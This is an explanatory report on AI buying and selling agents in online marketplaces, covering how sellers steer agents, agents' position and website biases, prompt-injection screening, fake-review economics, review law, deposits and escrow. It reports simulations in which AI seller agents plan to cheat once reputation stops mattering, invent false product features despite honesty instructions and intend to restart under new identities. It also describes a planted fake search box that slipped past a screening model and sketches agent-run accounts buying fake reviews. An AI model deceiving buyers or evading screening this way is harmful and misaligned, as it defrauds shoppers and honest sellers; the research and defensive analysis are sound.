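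Sellers can also steer an agent without lying or planting instructions. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, added one sentence to one of them, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. That price rise is what the sentence is worth to the seller. For each of six kinds of sentence, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, but the sentences' worth ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent of the price, or $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones.

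One of the most valuable statements a seller could make was that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, when a rival's listing said that one in ten returns it. The two statements mean the same thing, so a marketplace that removed every false claim would not stop this influence. Most of the models in the test were older, such as GPT-4o.

Signed mandates don't prevent sellers from steering AI buyers. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested attacks on AP2, found that text in a product description could change how an agent ranked products.

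### Newer models

Tests from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the crudest bias, choosing the first option whatever it offers, has largely disappeared from capable models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models pairs of New York hotels and then swapped the order. Five models, all small or older, picked the first hotel at least 88 per cent of the time. The others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to what the hotels offered, with milder leanings towards one position. A supplier that runs a small model to save money could still expose its customers to the cruder bias.

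The models that did compare the hotels chose differently. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. The higher price may suit travellers who want a better room, but a shopper who hasn't stated a preference gets whatever the model tends to choose.

Recent models also strongly favour some websites over others offering items that meet the same requirements. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in all 12 models it tested, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using real search results for products, hotels and research papers. All 12 preferred Walmart, for instance, while GPT-5.4-nano avoided eBay, which other models favoured.

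The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, and the agent chose only one of them, it chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time in the median case. With the sites reversed, it did so 2 per cent of the time. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones, so this bias doesn't necessarily fade as models improve.

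Neither Kireyev nor Song and colleagues repeated the test in which offers arrive one after another, so it is unknown whether the best models of late 2026 still accept the first offer so readily. They also did not test Meta's Muse.

### What a marketplace can do

An operator can give agents product facts in separate fields, such as a kettle's capacity, power and total price. This leaves less room for persuasive wording and makes comparison easier. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information about an item reduced agents' preference for certain websites, as did a prompt telling them not to rely on their preconceptions about those sites. But when Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain list of product data, the models still responded strongly to position and to the Overall Pick label. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

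These tests also assumed the facts were accurate. On a live site, the operator would have to verify them, perhaps by checking safety certificates against official records. It could start with the facts agents most often base their choices on, since checking every field for millions of products would be very expensive. False ratings need separate treatment because they come from outside the listing.

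Screening is meant to catch planted text before an agent acts on it. *PIArena* (2026) divides defences against planted instructions into detection, which looks for them, and prevention, which aims to keep the agent on its task even after it reads one. A marketplace can run detection on every listing and review. It has less control over prevention, which mostly depends on the agent's supplier.

Detection fails when the planted material looks normal. *WARD* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker added a box to a page of Kleinanzeigen, a German classifieds site. The box resembled the site's own search tool and listed ten invented bicycles, and the screening model classified it as harmless. A stricter setting would probably have caught it, but would also have wrongly flagged more pages. An ordinary seller could not easily add a box to the operator's page, so a marketplace that keeps sellers'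 text visibly separate from its own can detect planted material more easily than a general web filter can.

On the supplier's side, *SecPO* (2026) reports that training a model to resist planted instructions substantially reduced the success of attacks it had not seen before. The model completed 43 of 60 ordinary tasks both before and after training. That is encouraging, because a useful agent still has to act on a poor rating or a high price while ignoring an instruction hidden beside them.

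Randomising the order of equivalent listings would give sellers an equal chance at the best position, but it would protect shoppers less. Researchers routinely shuffle positions to measure bias, but the studies here did not test shuffling as a market rule. Suppose three shops offer the same bicycle repair at $50, $55 and $60, and an agent always takes the first listing. In a random order, the agent picks the cheapest only a third of the time and pays $55 on average. If the marketplace sorted suitable offers by total price, the same bias would lead the agent to the cheapest one, though sellers might then cut quality to reach the top.

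Bansal and colleagues' results are a good reason to try an equal response window, which holds sellers' replies and delivers them together, though their simulation didn't test one. The simulation more directly supports short lists of good matches, which brought agents close to the best possible result. But a short list gives the operator more power over which sellers an agent sees.

Operators can also disclose sponsorship in a form that software can read, such as a field in the product data that marks a paid placement. Allouah and colleagues' agents penalized sponsored products both on the page and in the data list, so agents do detect the label. The penalty makes advertisements less valuable, which gives an operator that sells them a reason to leave the field out. It also hurts good products whose sellers paid for placement.

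A label in the marketplace's data does not cover payments to the agent's own supplier. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) notes that people can scroll past or block an ordinary advertisement because it is separate from the other results. In a conversation, the same sentence can be both a recommendation and an advertisement. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments with 2,012 people, in which an AI that actively promoted sponsored e-books led many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. Those people were not significantly more likely to accept a dollar in place of the book, so the AI may not have persuaded them to choose books they valued less.

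### What simulations leave out

Most of these experiments measure a single choice among fixed options. In a live market, sellers watch what agents buy and change their prices and listings in response. In one case of the mathematical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026), human shoppers pay too little attention to differences in quality, which holds down the price of the better products. An agent that judges quality correctly removes that restraint, so prices can rise. A test with fixed prices would record the agent's better choice but miss the price increase.

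Simulated customers are also a weak substitute for real ones. In one exercise in *MatrAIx* (2026), different AI models played the same invented shoppers considering the same offer. With GPT 5.5, 98.3 per cent of the shoppers hesitated over the price, but with Claude Opus 4.8 only 27 per cent did. A company would have drawn opposite conclusions about its price depending on which model it used.

In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, agents did not learn from earlier purchases and businesses had no reputation to lose. Real merchants who cheat risk refunds and bad reviews, so manipulation could be less common than the simulation suggests. It could also be more common, because real merchants can keep trying new wording until something works. Project Deal involved real people and goods, but Anthropic did not set it up to be adversarial.

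A marketplace could learn more by randomly showing different layouts on its own site to agents that identify themselves, then comparing prices paid, returns and complaints. When agents shop through a browser, the operator would often not know whose choices it was measuring.

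## Fake reviews, fake shops and false claims

Like people, AI buyers respond to star ratings and review counts, so a seller who fakes them can sell more to both. Sellers were buying fake reviews long before language models could write them, and economists have studied the practice closely on Amazon.

### How a seller buys a review

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), the economists He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were seeking fake reviews, then followed those products' ratings, prices and sales ranks on Amazon. On an average day in 2020 they found 23 such groups, with about 16,000 members each. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

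A seller posts a photograph of a kettle in a group and offers it free. Someone replies, and the two move to private messages. The reviewer searches Amazon for "electric kettle" instead of following a link from the seller, which Amazon's software might detect. The reviewer then buys the kettle in the photograph at full price, so Amazon labels the later review a "Verified Purchase". The seller usually asks the reviewer to wait ten days and then post a long five-star review with pictures. After the review appears, the seller refunds the price through PayPal. About 15 per cent of the products also came with a cash commission, averaging $6.24.

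Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of these products' reviews, but half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review went up. Half of the campaigns to recruit reviewers lasted six days or less, so a typical seller had finished buying reviews and used them to sell goods weeks before Amazon acted.

### What a fake review costs and earns

Most of the cost is the product that the seller gives away. He and colleagues calculate it as:

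cost of one fake review = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission)

With their figures of about 6.6 per cent for tax, 2.9 per cent for PayPal and 8 per cent for Amazon, the seller of a $25 product that costs $15 to make pays about $19.40 for each fake review. An ordinary sale earns the seller $8 after Amazon's commission, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. A better product that costs $20 to make and sells at the same price earns only $3 a sale, so a review must bring in 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for sellers of cheaply made goods.

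After recruiting began, the number of new reviews each week roughly doubled, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The reviews may not have caused all of this, because many sellers also cut prices and advertised more. In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting around that time, and those products gained almost no reviews, so He and colleagues used them as a control group for the other 1,307. On Amazon a lower sales rank means more sales, and the paper reports that fake reviews reduced the rank by 45.5 per cent relative to the control group. However, its coefficient of −0.375 on the logarithm of the rank corresponds to a fall of 31 per cent, which is still large.

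The gains faded when sellers stopped buying fake reviews. Ratings fell below their starting level, and one-star reviews became more common. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when sellers began recruiting reviewers, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after recruiting ended. These ratings suggest that most of the sellers who bought reviews were promoting lower-quality products. Some economists had argued that fake reviews might work like advertising, by helping good new products get noticed.

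A later study of the same trade, reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, found that sellers who bought reviews increased their unit sales by an average of 27.2 per cent, while honest sellers' sales fell by 4.4 per cent. Fake reviews also lead shoppers to choose worse products. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) used a shopping experiment to estimate that loss at about 12 cents for every dollar spent, and found that teaching people about fake reviews reduced it by 44 per cent.

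A George Mason University study, described in Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026), suggests that businesses can also lose consumers' trust by using fake positive reviews. Losing trust threatens a restaurant with regular customers more than a seller who can reopen under another name.

### What has changed since 2020

In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) found that sellers still openly recruit reviewers on Facebook by offering free products or commissions. Specialised websites run similar schemes using people or bots.

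Language models have made writing fake reviews almost free, but this saves the seller little, because the reviewer used to write the text as part of the deal. The seller still has to pay about $19.40 for a purchase made through a believable account.

A seller could reduce that cost by using agents to run the buying accounts. It would no longer have to give anything away and could post an empty parcel to an address it controls. On the $25 product, it would pay about $1.64 in tax, $2 in commission and perhaps $4 in postage, or about $7.64 in all, which is less than the profit on one real sale. The accounts would need a convincing history, since sellers in the Facebook groups recruited only Americans who had reviewed before. An agent could build one by browsing and buying cheap items for a few months. Running many accounts this way is a Sybil attack, and the seller's main difficulty would be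 finding enough payment cards and delivery addresses that do not lead back to the same person.

### How common AI-written reviews are

*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports results from Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text. Pangram's detector flagged 909 of the 30,000 reviews it collected from the first pages of 500 Amazon best-sellers. Of the flagged reviews, 74 per cent gave five stars, compared with 59 per cent of the others. Spero gives no false-positive rate, the share of human-written reviews that the detector wrongly flags. A rate of 1 per cent would account for nearly 300 of the 909.

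Another vendor's estimate is ten times higher. *31.5% of Holiday Shopping Reviews Are Likely Fake, New Study Reveals* (2024), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, describes the reviews as "likely fake" in its headline but "likely AI-generated" in its text. Neither vendor measured fraud. An AI-written review can be honest, as when a customer who bought the kettle asks ChatGPT to write up three complaints about the lid. The people in the Facebook groups, meanwhile, wrote their fake reviews by hand.

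A 2023 British government study estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, whether written by a person or by AI. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites that figure as background to its experiments on whether anyone can spot AI-written fake reviews.

### Whether people and AI models can spot them

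Meng and colleagues took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT o1 write 25 more from product details. They told the model to vary the length, add spelling mistakes and match the tone to the star rating. When 288 British adults judged whether each review was real or AI-written, they were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, and recognised only 35.8 per cent of the AI-written reviews. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100. People tended to suspect glowing, polished reviews, so a fraudster can deceive more of them with a four-star review that contains a typing error.

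Seven leading AI models from early 2025 did the same task and identified about 9 per cent of the AI-written reviews. Grok-3 classified every review as real, and ChatGPT o1 rarely identified the reviews it had written itself. Newer models may do better. The experiment tested only whether a person or an AI had written each review, so it could not detect whether any of the 25 human reviews had been paid for.

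Other research gives similar results for people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, summarises experiments in which people told AI-written text from human writing with 50 to 52 per cent accuracy. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. People who use language models for writing every day do much better, at least with non-fiction. A marketplace could hire such people to check doubtful cases, but not to read millions of reviews.

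Repetition can also sway AI buyers. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) found that many reviews with no facts about the product can change how an AI system ranks products. It proposes grouping reviews by the claims they make about a product's features, so that 200 reviews calling a kettle "amazing" add no evidence, and 30 saying it boils quickly don't count as 30 separate pieces of evidence. A seller can respond by having a model write fake reviews full of product details, as Meng and colleagues did. Grouping limits how much the seller gains by repeating a detail, but cannot show whether the detail is true.

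AI buyers have some reason to prefer products with many reviews, since the UCLA research found that a high review count is one of the better signs of an honest rating. It could become a less reliable sign if agent-run accounts make reviews cheap to produce in large numbers.

### A detector at marketplace scale

Commercial detectors trained to identify AI-written text do much better than general chatbots. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested several on reviews of research papers. Pangram's detector flagged none of the entirely human-written reviews, and GPTZero's flagged 1 per cent. When people had written the reviews and used AI only to polish them, each detector classified just over 3 per cent as AI-written. Product reviews are harder to judge because they are short. The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues analysed averaged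 30 words.

Even a small error rate matters when a marketplace receives many reviews. Amazon said 125 million customers contributed nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings in 2022, though many of these were probably stars without text. Suppose a marketplace receives 100 million written reviews a year, and 3 per cent are AI-written fakes. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest reviews would catch 2.7 million fakes a year, but would also flag 970,000 honest reviews.

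Of the 3 million fakes, the detector catches 2.7 million. Of the 97 million honest reviews, it flags 970,000. The marketplace therefore flags 3.67 million reviews, and 26 per cent of them are honest. The general formula is:

share of flagged reviews that are honest = (honest reviews × false-positive rate) ÷ (all flagged reviews)

| Fakes among all reviews | False-positive rate | Fakes caught | Honest reviews flagged | Honest share of flagged reviews |
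|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 2,700,000 | 970,000 | 26% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 2,700,000 | 97,000 | 3% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450,000 | 995,000 | 69% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 450,000 | 99,500 | 18% |

If fakes are rare, the same detector mostly flags honest customers. The table also assumes that every AI-written review is fake. If a third of those reviews came from real customers who had used a chatbot for help, the first row would include another 900,000 honest reviews, and just over half of all flagged reviews would be honest. A marketplace that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove honest reviews from many customers who had written badly in a second language and asked an AI to tidy the text. Marketplaces should instead use the score to decide which accounts to investigate.

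### Fake shops, false damage claims and stolen accounts

There is much less evidence on other kinds of fraud. There seems to be no public measurement of AI-assisted refund claims or account theft comparable to the record of those 1,500 Amazon products, and many of the available figures come from companies that sell fraud screening. It is clearer how agents reduce a fraudster's work than how much money they have cost victims.

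An imitation shop copies a real shop's pictures and policies, takes payment, and sends nothing or something worthless. An agent can copy the pages in minutes, then spend weeks assuring customers that their parcels are on the way, which delays their complaints. A fraudster on the open web needs little more than a web address and a way to take payments, but one on a marketplace must also pass the operator's identity checks or rent an account from someone who has. The operator can also withhold payment until the goods arrive.

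Shoppers lose that protection if their agent takes them elsewhere, as Muse did when it sent people to mirrors of eBay's listings. That was an isolated case and is not known to have involved fraud, but a swindler could set up a mirror site to cheat shoppers.

A shop can also trade honestly until it has enough orders to make cheating worthwhile. In a simulated market where only reputation restrained sellers, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that every AI seller planned to cheat near the end, when it had no future sales to lose, even though nobody had told it to. The result concerns the agents' plans, not customers' losses, but it gives operators a reason to watch for an established shop that suddenly cuts its prices and takes far more orders than usual.

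Refund fraud needs even less preparation. A shopper photographs an undamaged kettle, uses an image model to add a crack, and sends the picture to the shop. Many shops refund cheap items without asking for them back, because return postage would cost too much. Suppose a shop receives 100 claims for $20 kettles, five of them false, and return postage is $8 per kettle. If it asks for every kettle back and the five false claimants give up, it saves $100 but spends $760 on the honest claimants' postage.

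Asking for the kettle back in a random one in ten claims would cost about $76. This would not pay for itself on these 100 claims, but someone who made 30 false claims would have a 96 per cent chance of being asked to return at least one kettle. The shop could then look more closely at accounts that repeatedly drop their claims when it asks for the goods. A fraudster could avoid that pattern by using 30 accounts, so the shop would also have to compare addresses and payment cards. It could also ask for a short video, although image tools will probably make that less useful over time.

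A thief who takes over a shopper's account can spend from the saved card. A seller's account may be worth more to the thief, because its good record makes buyers less suspicious. The thief changes the bank details, lists popular goods at low prices and collects the payouts before the real owner notices. Agents can automate the tedious parts, such as trying leaked passwords on many sites and answering customers.

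The operator can require a new identity check when someone changes a seller's bank details, notify the old contact address, and hold payouts for a few days. None of these steps requires the operator to recognise an agent. Checks on behaviour help less, because a customer's own agent can look like a thief. Payment tokens tied to one agent make stolen card details less valuable, but they don't protect a seller's payouts.

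### Which defences work

**Purchase verification** makes a fake review more expensive but doesn't prove that a review is honest. Among the products that He and colleagues followed, 98 per cent of the reviews Amazon later deleted came from verified purchases, compared with 96 per cent of those it kept. Pangram found the verified-purchase badge on 93 per cent of the reviews it flagged. The badge is still worth having, because without it a seller could post thousands of AI-written reviews for almost nothing. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy verification are now vulnerable to automated fraud.

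**Network analysis** detects fake reviews from who reviewed which products, rather than from the wording. One of the researchers behind the method explained in the science magazine Nautilus that sellers who buy reviews have to use the same fairly small group of people. If a kettle, a dog lead and a phone case share 40 reviewers, the overlap is probably not a coincidence. The UCLA Anderson Review reports 93 per cent accuracy for a test of this kind.

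When few products have bought reviews, this test too can make more false accusations than correct ones. If 200 of 10,000 products have bought reviews and the test is wrong 7 per cent of the time for products with and without them, it will correctly flag 186 products and wrongly flag 686. It is still a better long-term choice than judging the prose of reviews, because AI-written text does not help a seller evade it. The seller would instead need many accounts that each review only a few of its products.

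**Prompt deletion** has the best evidence behind it, from Amazon's purge of reviews in March 2020. Sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers gained almost no reviews, and their sales did not rise. The purge mainly targeted individual reviewers. Removing one account that has sold dozens of reviews can affect many products at once. In ordinary months Amazon deleted a large share of the reviews, but too late to prevent the extra sales. Amazon also does not seem to have lowered these products in its search results, where they kept their improved positions for at least two months after recruiting ended. Lowering them would make fake reviews less profitable.

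**Delayed publication** would give investigators time to notice a pattern before the reviews affect sales. Since half of Amazon's deletions took more than 53 days, a two-week hold would achieve little unless the checks also became faster. A hold would also delay a customer's warning that a heater had caught fire. The marketplace could avoid this by publishing the text at once but leaving the stars out of the average until it had checked the account. This would protect AI buyers less well, because they would still read the text.

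**Lawsuits against brokers**, who match sellers with reviewers, have no clear record of success. Amazon confirms in *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* that it takes legal action against them. Six years after He and colleagues saw Facebook groups reappear, Osborne found the trade still operating openly.

Platforms prefer to publish how much they have blocked. Amazon reports that it stopped hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025. Trustpilot, a website for reviewing businesses, removed 7.8 million fake reviews, more than one in ten of those it received, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) covers both these figures and the research Trustpilot published with them on how AI recommendations make reviews more important to businesses.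 Trustpilot has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Neither number shows how many fakes remain. A site that removes 9 million fakes has caught 90 per cent of them if there were 10 million, but only 30 per cent if there were 30 million. When the count goes up, the site may have become better at finding fakes or may have received more. The count also includes honest reviews removed by mistake. Outside investigators would get a more useful figure by checking the accounts and purchases behind a random sample of published reviews.

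Platforms may be reluctant to commission that audit. In a simulation in *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025), fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but quietly removing them is the worst policy for short-run revenue, because the platform loses the extra sales they generated and shoppers don't become more trusting.

### The law in the United States and Britain

In the United States, the FTC published its Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials in late 2024. Under the rule, a business may not create, buy or spread reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer used the product, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains. It also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, which covers the Facebook refunds. The rule also restricts the suppression of bad reviews. A customer who used the product and had a chatbot write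 the review has not misrepresented anything, so Spero overstates the law in calling AI-generated reviews illegal.

The rule lets the FTC go straight to federal court and seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each review separately, a seller with 100 fake reviews could owe $5.3 million. The agency began with warning letters, which do not establish that a company broke the law. According to another law firm, KJK (2026), the letters mentioned companies that paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and reviews by people who had never used the product.

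In May 2026 the government filed a complaint against Premium Home Service that seeks penalties under the rule, among other claims, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Two later FTC cases also involved reviews. In October a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics, which the agency accuses of deceptive reviews and false promises to victims of sextortion. In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay customers $100 million, according to Newsroom America. The allegations included suppressing negative reviews, breaking shipping promises and making misleading statements about its supply chains, so it is hard to tell from the sum what the reviews alone would have cost SHEIN.

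American penalties may not worry a seller abroad. He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70 per cent of the products they studied, and 84 per cent of those products came from sellers in China. Amazon can close such a seller's account or hold its payouts much more easily than the FTC can collect a fine. However, the American rule generally does not make a site liable merely for hosting other people's fake reviews.

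British law puts more responsibility on the site. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and paid reviews that do not disclose the payment. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global turnover. Amazon and Google gave the CMA formal commitments on fake reviews in 2025, after it investigated them under older law.

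The CMA checked more than 100 publishers of reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 firms. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), 90 per cent of those firms made changes, though that figure does not measure how many fake reviews disappeared. On 27 March 2026 the CMA opened five investigations, the first formal fake-review cases under the new Act, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. They cover how businesses obtain and moderate reviews and turn them into star ratings, which AI buyers also read. When it announced the cases, the CMA had not decided whether any of the five businesses had broken the law.

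## Reputation, deposits and escrow

A marketplace can punish a dishonest seller without going to court, either by damaging the seller's reputation or by keeping money the seller has left with it. Relying on reputation is cheaper because nobody has to set money aside. A seller who expects to sell 500 kettles next year at a profit of $8 each would lose $4,000 if buyers stopped trusting the shop, so cheating one of them out of $40 is not worth it.

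### Why free identities weaken reputation

Reputation only works if a seller cannot leave a bad one behind. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when anyone can drop one name and take another for free. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they earn one point each. If only one cheats, the cheat earns two points and the cooperator loses one. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

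Everyone can cooperate if names are permanent, because players refuse to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. But a player who can freely change names can cheat and then return as a newcomer with a clean record.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they build a record. In Friedman and Resnick's model, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, so a player who cheats and returns under a new identity loses more than the cheating gained. Innocent newcomers are cheated too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If a tenth of the players leave each round and are replaced, the average payoff falls from 1 point a round to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. On eBay, the worse treatment may take the form of lower prices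 for new sellers. Among people trading Magic cards online, newcomers had to mail their cards first.

Agents also make it easier to start over under a new identity. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, about 63 per cent of AI sellers showed an intention to do so when ratings were the only restraint.

### How large a deposit must be

A deposit gives sellers something to lose even if they have no future on the site. Cheating does not pay if:

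q(L + B) ≥ g

To deter cheating, the deposit a cheater forfeits if caught must be at least g ÷ q − L, where g is the gain from cheating, q is the chance of being caught and L is the value of the reputation lost.

Suppose a seller can gain $200 by sending a broken camera, has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and would lose a reputation worth $100 if caught. The deposit must be at least $200 ÷ 0.5 − $100, or $300. A seller with a disposable identity has no reputation to lose, so the minimum rises to $400. The same minimum applies to an established seller who is about to close the shop, because the reputation will soon be of no use. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* cites earlier research in which negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left.

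The chance of being caught matters more than the reputation here. If that chance falls to one in ten, the deposit must be $1,900 with the reputation and $2,000 without it. A fixed deposit also becomes too small as a shop grows. A seller with ten open camera orders could gain $2,000 by cheating all ten buyers, so the deposit would have to be $3,900 at the original one-in-two chance of being caught.

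Large deposits are hard on honest sellers if the marketplace makes mistakes. If it wrongly took a $300 deposit on one honest order in 100, honest sellers would lose an average of $3 an order. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace that could see complaints but not whether they were justified. A strong penalty proportional to complaints cost honest sellers 9 per cent of their sales. That loss disappeared when the marketplace ignored complaints up to about 7.5 per cent of orders, a little above the 5 per cent rate at which satisfied customers complained by mistake.

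A marketplace could allow the same tolerance before it takes a deposit. But tolerance fails when cheated buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones, which is likely for claims a buyer cannot check, such as that cotton is organic.

### Whether AI sellers respond

The condition assumes that the seller weighs the gain against the loss, but Yang and colleagues' AI sellers often did not. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the product features they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. Losing reputation and sales alone barely changed this. They invented far fewer features when the software also prompted them to reconsider their behaviour after each fall in their rating. A deposit may therefore work mainly through the merchant running the agent, who notices that $300 is missing and changes the agent. The four models tested, including GPT-4.1 mini and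 Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer the best available, and newer ones may connect a loss with its cause without being prompted.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tested deposits in a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, who traded for ten rounds. In five runs they had only ratings, and in another five sellers could also back a claim with a deposit. Passing off a poor product as a good one earned a seller $2 more than honest dealing, but a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and win the seller's $8 deposit. Ignoring reputation, a seller would therefore expect to earn the same from cheating as from honest dealing if the chance of a challenge were one in four.

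With deposits, average counterfeit sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14, and both sellers and buyers did better overall. But the size of that fall depends heavily on the set-up. In runs where sellers could exchange messages and received news of some financial pressure, counterfeit sales averaged fewer than ten even without deposits. When the news was of a price war, deposits made little difference. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues also found that deposits limited deception by AI agents in a market with 250 human participants.

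### How escrow works, and where it breaks

Escrow reduces what a seller can gain by cheating, because the seller does not get the buyer's money right away. The sale of a $200 used camera could work as follows.

1. The buyer pays the marketplace, which holds the $200 and tells the seller to post the camera.
2. The seller posts it with a tracking number, and the carrier's scan shows that the parcel has arrived.
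3. The buyer has a few days to inspect it. If the buyer approves or does nothing, the marketplace pays the seller.
4. If the buyer objects, the marketplace keeps the money while both sides send evidence. It then pays the seller, refunds the buyer or divides the sum.

If the marketplace can take back the whole gain whenever it catches a cheat, the seller profits from cheating only when it isn't caught. The condition becomes q(L + B) ≥ (1 − q)g, and the deposit needed for the camera falls from $300 to $100, or from $400 to $200 for a disposable identity. Escrow also helps when an agent makes a mistake, because a payment still in escrow is fairly easy to undo. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists rollbacks, which void or undo what an agent has done, among the tools that agents need.

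The weak point of escrow is the evidence of delivery. A carrier's scan shows that a parcel reached an address, but not what was inside. A dishonest seller can ship a worthless item, and an honest seller can't easily disprove a buyer who falsely claims to have received one. Some faults appear only after the marketplace has paid the seller, as when a "new" battery fails in its second month. A buyer can copy a digital file before asking for a refund, and a service such as bicycle repair produces no parcel to track. If a shopper has told an agent to confirm purchases on arrival, the agent may read the carrier's delivery message and release the money before anyone has opened the box.

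When the evidence is poor, the marketplace has to decide whom to believe. Usually believing buyers encourages false damage claims, while usually believing sellers encourages them to ship bricks instead of the goods. The marketplace could deter false claims by charging buyers a fee to complain, but the fee would also discourage honest complaints. If it cut the camera seller's chance of being caught from one in two to one in four, the deposit needed without escrow would rise from $300 to $700.

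Holding money also leaves sellers with less to spend on stock. A shop that sells $1,000 of goods a day and waits 14 days for payment always has $14,000 it cannot use.

### A simulated society of traders

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight ways of governing a market of AI agents. Eighteen traders, all copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A trader lost one point for each unit it made and gained three for each unit it consumed of a good it needed. Each trader bartered with seven to nine neighbours and could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing back. The traders were instructed to care only about their own score.

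Each arm of the experiment ran once, for 200 rounds. The researchers added four programmed cheats after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, when cheats made up nearly half the market. They measured the average points that honest traders earned over the whole run, and how equally the traders shared the gains.

| Arm | How it worked | Points per honest trader |
|---|---|---|
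| Mediation | A neutral party carried out the trade if both sides asked it to | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Traders could drop neighbours and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | Software warned, fined and then suspended offenders | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Traders could send messages and warnings | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A trader who broke a signed contract paid six points | 1,130 |
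| Public reputation | Everyone saw a score based on past trades | 1,105 |
| Complaints | The victim paid to file, and the guilty party paid compensation | 852 |
| Paid punishment | Spending one point cost the target three | 685 |

Mediation was the only arm in which honest traders earned more at each successive stage as cheats arrived. The automatic regulator shared the gains more equally, scoring 0.068 on the Gini index, where zero means perfect equality, compared with 0.221 for mediation. Contracts did badly because they discouraged trade. Traders completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with communication alone. They also broke about a fifth of the signed contracts that came due.

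Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats in the mediation arm with AI saboteurs and tried six sets of instructions. The most damaging instructions, to cite real trades and invent bad motives for them, cut honest traders' earnings by 13.3 per cent. Honest traders could not check the alleged motives. The first set of instructions raised honest traders' earnings by 14 per cent, to 1,773 points. Ng and Shen suggest that those saboteurs gave honest traders more chances to trade, but each version was run only once, so the rise could also have been luck. That 217-point rise is about twice the gap between public reputation and communication alone, so the order of the middle arms may also be luck. Mediation's 347-point lead over communication is more convincing.

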